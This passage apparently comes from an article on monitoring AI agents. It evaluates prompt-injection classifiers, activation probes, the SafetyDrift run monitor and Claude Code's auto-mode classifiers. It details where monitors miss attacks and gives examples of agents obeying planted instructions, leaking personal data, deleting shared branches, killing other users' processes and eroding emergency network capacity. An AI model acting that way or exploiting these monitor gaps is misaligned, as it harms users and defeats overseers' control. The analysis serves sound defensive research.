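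PIGuard, the best classifier on BIPIA, caught almost nothing on AgentDojo. Liu traces this to its training data, which includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The data also includes 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts outside tool results. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool results containing the 53 instructions and 55.8% of the ones with new instructions. Training on an attack's wording apparently didn't help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs's developers trained their classifier on documents and tool results with planted instructions. Liu found no overlap between five of that classifier's training sources and the attacks in the benchmarks.

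A published detection rate is therefore a poor guide to how well a classifier will work in another system. False positive rates are more dependable, since the classifiers ranked similarly by false positives on the two agent benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.28 for detection. An operator can easily measure false positives on its own agent's tool results. The operator will probably see somewhat worse detection than Liu did, because Liu set each 1% threshold on the test data.

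Planted instructions are especially hard to catch when they ask for a harmless task unrelated to the user's request. On BIPIA's attacks of this kind, PIGuard caught 93%, the next best classifier caught 39%, and the others caught at most 20%. These classifiers look for instructions, so they can't detect planted text that contains none, such as a false price.

A general-purpose language model can do the same job if it receives the user's request along with the tool result. Liu's two judges of this kind caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks on the agent benchmarks at a 1% false positive rate, fewer than the best classifiers. Results also depend on the judge's prompt. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tried four prompts for a judge model, and detection of indirect injections ranged from 11%, with a 1.4% false positive rate, to 93%, with an 18.9% false positive rate.

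### Reading the model's internal activity

A monitor can also examine the agent's activations, as the Assistant Axis does for a chatbot's manner. An early example is TaskTracker, which Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced in 2024 to detect that a model has left its task. It compares the model's activations before and after it reads outside data:

Δ = h_after − h_before

A classifier then judges whether Δ looks like the change that ordinary data produces or like the change that follows a planted instruction.

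Many newer monitors use a single measurement. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, take the activations h just before the agent begins its reply and calculate

p = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result into a probability. This classifier, called a linear probe, adds little computation because the model has to compute h anyway, and it produces the probability before the agent starts its reply. As *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains, a monitor that needs activations from the reply can't stop the reply from starting.

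Researchers often measure probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. According to *DriftNet* (2026), Dong and colleagues' probes scored above 0.90 on eight models.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that test scores for these probes can be misleading. In the usual test, the harmless cases come from other moments in the same attacked runs, when the agent had read less text or was at a different step. Kale and Vishwanath used just seven numbers, such as the step number and the length of the latest tool result, to separate harmless cases from injected ones. They reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without access to the model.

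For a fairer test, they compared each attack with harmless cases at the same moment of the same task. These included "clean twins" from runs without the attack and "look-alikes" that had the attack's formatting but contained a harmless notice. They also inserted harmless instructions to people, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. They trained a new probe with clean twins and look-alikes among its harmless examples. The table shows the median percentage flagged across six open-weight models. Applications labeled "familiar" also appeared in training, but with different tasks.

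| Case | Usual probe, familiar applications | New probe, familiar applications | Usual probe, new applications | New probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80 | 17 | 70 | 6 |
| Harmless look-alikes | 98 | 11 | 94 | 10 |
| Harmless instructions to people | 90 | 33 | 82 | 15 |
| Attacks in plain text | 98 | 96 | 95 | 58 |
| Attacks that the agent obeyed (stricter threshold) | 79 | 95 | 80 | 82 |

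The new probe also used a different method to fit its weights. That method accounts for most of the gain on attacks that the agent obeyed in familiar applications, since it reached 91% even with the old training data. The drop in false alarms came mainly from the new examples.

The usual probe's weakness matters less when the threshold is strict. In new applications, Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold so that each probe flagged 1% of the application's own harmless results. The usual probe then caught 87% of the attacks that the agent obeyed, while the new probe caught 74%. TaskTracker avoids one of the misleading cues because it takes both of its measurements from the same conversation, but the length and formatting of the new text could still affect the difference between the two measurements.

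It isn't clear how much information the activations add beyond the text. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple text classifier on the same examples, and it separated AgentDojo's attacks from their clean counterparts at least as well as the new probe did. But the classifier's threshold, set on the training applications, did not carry over to new ones, where it caught only 38% of the attacks that agents obeyed, compared with the probe's 82%. Fomin also found that a probe did better than a judge model. The probe caught 68.2% of indirect injections at a 3.5% false positive rate, while the judge caught 46.0%.

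An agent won't necessarily obey an instruction that a probe detects. The agents in Kale and Vishwanath's runs carried out the attacker's task only 9 to 30% of the time, depending on the model. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) edited activations to find where they affect behaviour. In controlled tests on Qwen, a probe could distinguish instructions from data earlier in the model's processing than the point where edits strongly changed the agent's choice of tool.

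Like activation capping, these methods need access to the activations. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic runs such probes on tool results in many of its products. Operators without that access have to rely on the text and on logs of what the agent did.

### Following a whole run with SafetyDrift

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent reads customer records, saves them to a file and sends an email that contains the customers' personal details as well as the summary. Each step looks reasonable for the task, but together they leak data. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) try to predict such outcomes from the preceding steps.

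The monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. The levels for data and tools can rise during a run but never fall. Twelve rules convert the 60 possible combinations into five risk states. An agent that has only read sensitive data is in the "mild" state. If it then does something irreversible over the network, such as sending an email, it enters the "violated" state.

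Dhodapkar and Pishori model the sequence of states as a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. They estimated the probabilities from 2,375 steps in 285 runs:

| Present state | Next: safe | Next: mild | Next: elevated | Next: critical | Next: violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
| Mild | – | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
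| Elevated | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |
| Violated | – | – | – | – | 100% |

"Violated" is an absorbing state, which means that a run never leaves it, just as an agent can't unsend an email. Let V_h(i) be the chance that a run now in state i reaches a violation within h steps. Then V_0(i) = 0 for the other four states, and

V_h(i) = P(i → violated) + Σ_j P(i → j) · V_{h−1}(j)

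where j covers the four states other than "violated". From the mild state, the chance is 13% within one step. Within two steps it is 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07, or about 24%, and within five it is about 46%.

As h grows, the chance approaches 100% from every state. Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that every unsupervised agent will eventually commit a violation, but this follows from a model in which risk never falls and runs never end. In practice, agents finish their tasks, and 171 of the 357 recorded runs ended without a violation.

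The monitor uses a separate chain for each of four kinds of task because their risks differ greatly. A research or communication task in the mild state has an 85% chance of a violation within five steps, while the chance in system administration and debugging is below 5% from any state. The monitor raises an alarm when the predicted chance passes a threshold.

On 72 test runs, the monitor caught 36 of 38 violations (94.7%) and raised false alarms on 4 of 34 safe runs (11.8%). Its alarms came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of the violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of the safe runs. Showing the language model the three latest actions raised these figures to 57.9% and 47.1%.

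The test set was small, so the actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 27%. A greater problem is that the type of task almost determines whether a violation occurs. In the full set of 357 runs, violations occurred in 180 of the 200 data-handling and communication runs and in only 6 of the 157 others. Flagging every data-handling and communication run before its first step would have caught 97% of the violations with a 12% false positive rate. The results therefore don't show that tracking the agent's risk state improves detection.

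The comparison with the judge model also gives SafetyDrift an advantage, because the monitor's own rules largely define what counts as a violation. The rules depend on the type of tool the agent uses, not on what it writes. If the purchasing assistant reads a confidential price agreement and then emails the supplier to ask for delivery on Tuesday, the run counts as a violation even though the email reveals nothing confidential. All the runs were simulated, nearly all used one model, Claude Sonnet, and the test runs probably repeated many of the training tasks.

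Other monitors of whole runs differ widely in how often they flag harmless runs. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors, which check recorded runs against precise rules. These catch most attacks but also flag 29.3% of harmless runs. The software company Snowflake reports that its monitor flags less than 0.2% of about 18,000 internal runs a day. A light model screens every run, and a stronger one examines those that look risky, along with the user's role and permissions. In a trial on about 12,000 runs by engineering staff, the monitor flagged three people. One flag was correct, because an agent had terminated a process for every user of a shared workspace. The other two people were doing ordinary development work that resembled a network scan. Snowflake gives no detection rate, so its low flag rate could partly reflect missed cases.

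### How often an alarm is right

Half of SafetyDrift's test runs ended in a violation, so 36 of its 40 alarms were correct. In ordinary use, harmful cases are much rarer. If a share π of all cases is harmful, d is the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a classifier detects 95% of planted tool results and flags 1% of harmless ones. The table shows the formula's results for this classifier at three base rates and for SafetyDrift's published figures.

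| Monitor | Harmful cases | Correct alarms per million cases | False alarms per million cases | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| Classifier | 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Classifier | 1 in 124,000 | 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% |
| SafetyDrift | 1 in 100 | 9,470 | 116,820 | 7.5% |

If one result in 10,000 is planted, the classifier's false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% for half of its alarms to be correct.

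The rate of 1 in 124,000 comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion public web addresses for nearly 4,000 typical phrases and confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages. The search would have missed attacks that were worded differently, so the true number is probably higher. Many of the instructions were fairly harmless. The most common instruction was to return random numbers, and about four-fifths of the instructions came from the sites' own operators, some of whom wanted to identify or deter automated visitors.

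The rate depends heavily on what an agent reads. Kale and Vishwanath cite an estimate of close to 1% for job applicants' CVs. About half of the same classifier's alarms would therefore be correct at a recruitment firm, but almost none would be on the open web.

### What an alarm can trigger

If fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct, blocking every flagged tool result would remove more than 99 harmless results for each planted one. A classifier that takes little compute can still be useful if its false alarms do little damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode of the coding agent with two monitors, one of which is a probe that screens tool results. When the probe flags a result, the harness still passes it to the agent but adds a warning to treat it with suspicion and keep to the user's request.

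The other monitor examines risky actions before the agent carries them out. It reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out tool results so that planted text can't influence the decision, and the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a dangerous action. One model first makes a quick yes-or-no check, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged.

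On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone had a false positive rate of 8.5%. The slower check reduced this to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

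Results can be much worse when requests are vague. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test on tasks such as cleaning up old files and restarting services. Auto mode let through 81% of the dangerous actions and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. By the summary's figures, nearly half of the missed actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows some types of action without a check. This account is second-hand, and Claude Opus made most of the judgements about which actions were dangerous.

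When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness prompts the user. A false alarm therefore usually means just one retry. If every block ended the session, even a 0.4% false-alarm rate would be hard to tolerate.

Using both monitors should help against planted instructions, since an attack has to get past each of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate without the extra safeguards was only 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so this test could hardly measure what the monitors added.

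People may be no better than classifiers at reviewing actions. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's auto mode classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than they would be with their own projects. Anthropic also sells the classifier, and the study doesn't measure false alarms. Still, a reviewer who receives 100 false alarms for every real attack is in much the same position as these testers.

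Careful review is more realistic when there are few flagged runs to check. Snowflake's flag rate amounts to at most 36 runs a day. An operator with more to review might train another program to pick out probable false alarms, but *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) warns that the runs a monitor has passed as safe may not resemble the safe runs it has wrongly flagged. The passed runs may therefore be poor training examples.

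### Checking before an action or after a run

The timing of a check determines what it can prevent and how much evidence it can use.

| Time of check | Evidence available | Delay for the user | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent reads a tool result | The result and the earlier context | One check per result | The agent acting on planted text |
| Before an action | The run so far and the proposed action | One check per action | The action itself |
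| After the run | The whole run and some of its consequences | None | Repeated or continuing harm |

In Dhodapkar and Pishori's test, a judge model took about 0.6 seconds per step, so checking 200 actions would add two minutes to a run. SafetyDrift's lookup takes less than a microsecond, but about 15% of steps take far longer because the monitor needs a language model to classify the action first.

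Second checks also take computing time. Kale and Vishwanath estimated how much for a system in which 1% of tool results carry an attack and each alarm triggers a one-second check. At the default threshold in familiar applications, the usual probe would lead to 88 hours of checking per million results, and the new probe to 21 hours.

A check after the run can use a slower and more capable model without keeping anyone waiting. It may also use evidence that did not exist earlier, such as a failed test or a complaint from a supplier. But it comes too late to stop an irreversible action, such as sending an email. It is therefore sensible to check irreversible actions before they happen and review the others afterward. Claude Code's auto mode partly works this way. It lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check, because the user can review the changes with version control, and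 sends riskier actions such as shell commands to a classifier.

*TrajAD* (2026) proposes a compromise: a monitor periodically examines the run so far. If it finds an error at step t, the harness stops the agent before step t + 1, returns to the state at step t − 1 and tries again. This preserves the work done before the error, but it can undo only what the harness controls, so returning the purchasing assistant to an earlier step doesn't cancel an order the supplier has already received.

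### When harmful and harmless cases look the same

Better training and a well-chosen threshold can reduce a monitor's errors, but only where harmful and harmless cases differ in something the monitor reads. Let x be everything it reads about a case, and a(x) the chance that it raises an alarm. If a harmful case and a harmless case both produce x, then

P(alarm | harmful case) = P(alarm | harmless case) = a(x)

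When harmful and harmless cases produce the same record, any change to the monitor changes the probability of flagging each by the same amount. If one in 500 cases with that record is harmful, one in 500 alarms on it will be correct at any threshold.

Ordinary inputs can lead to a bad action. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a project). The agent set out to delete the copies on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Another user could send the same request and want both sets deleted, so a monitor that reads only the request can't distinguish the two cases. A check on the proposed deletion can at least stop the agent until the user confirms what they meant.

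A user can also split a harmful request into parts that are harmless on their own. Snowflake gives the example of someone who spreads an attempt to break into another company's system over several innocent-looking requests. A monitor that keeps the whole conversation may recognise the pattern, but if the person uses separate accounts, the monitor also has to link those accounts.

Permitted steps can add up to a violation even without an attacker. Lotfi and colleagues describe an agent that divides capacity on a 5G mobile network and takes it from the emergency services in small steps. Each change passes its own check, but together they prevent those services from recovering within the required time. To catch this, the monitor has to keep a running total and compare it with the overall limit.

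Sometimes two cases differ only in a rule that neither assistant's context contains. Suppose compaction has removed the £500 limit from the purchasing assistant's context, and a second company's assistant never had such a limit. Both read the same request and the same £95 price, and each orders six cartridges for £570. Only the first order breaks a rule. A monitor that sees only the current contexts can't tell the orders apart, but one that keeps its own copy of each company's rules can.

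The remedy in all these cases is to give the monitor more information. Snowflake tested its monitor on about 6,000 sessions by staff whose job was to attack the company's systems. The monitor detected risky activity by every participant, but raised no alerts once it took account of what each was authorised to do. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested Anthropic's auto mode with synthetic attacks. Anthropic then gave the classifier facts about the surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, because sending code to a public repository may be a leak even if sending it to a private one is routine. The share of attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%.

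The necessary information may not exist in a usable form. Lotfi and colleagues note that most agent benchmarks come without a concrete written policy, and a company may also leave its rules unwritten. If employees know that orders from a certain supplier need a second opinion but nobody has written this down, neither the assistant nor its monitor has a rule to check those orders against.
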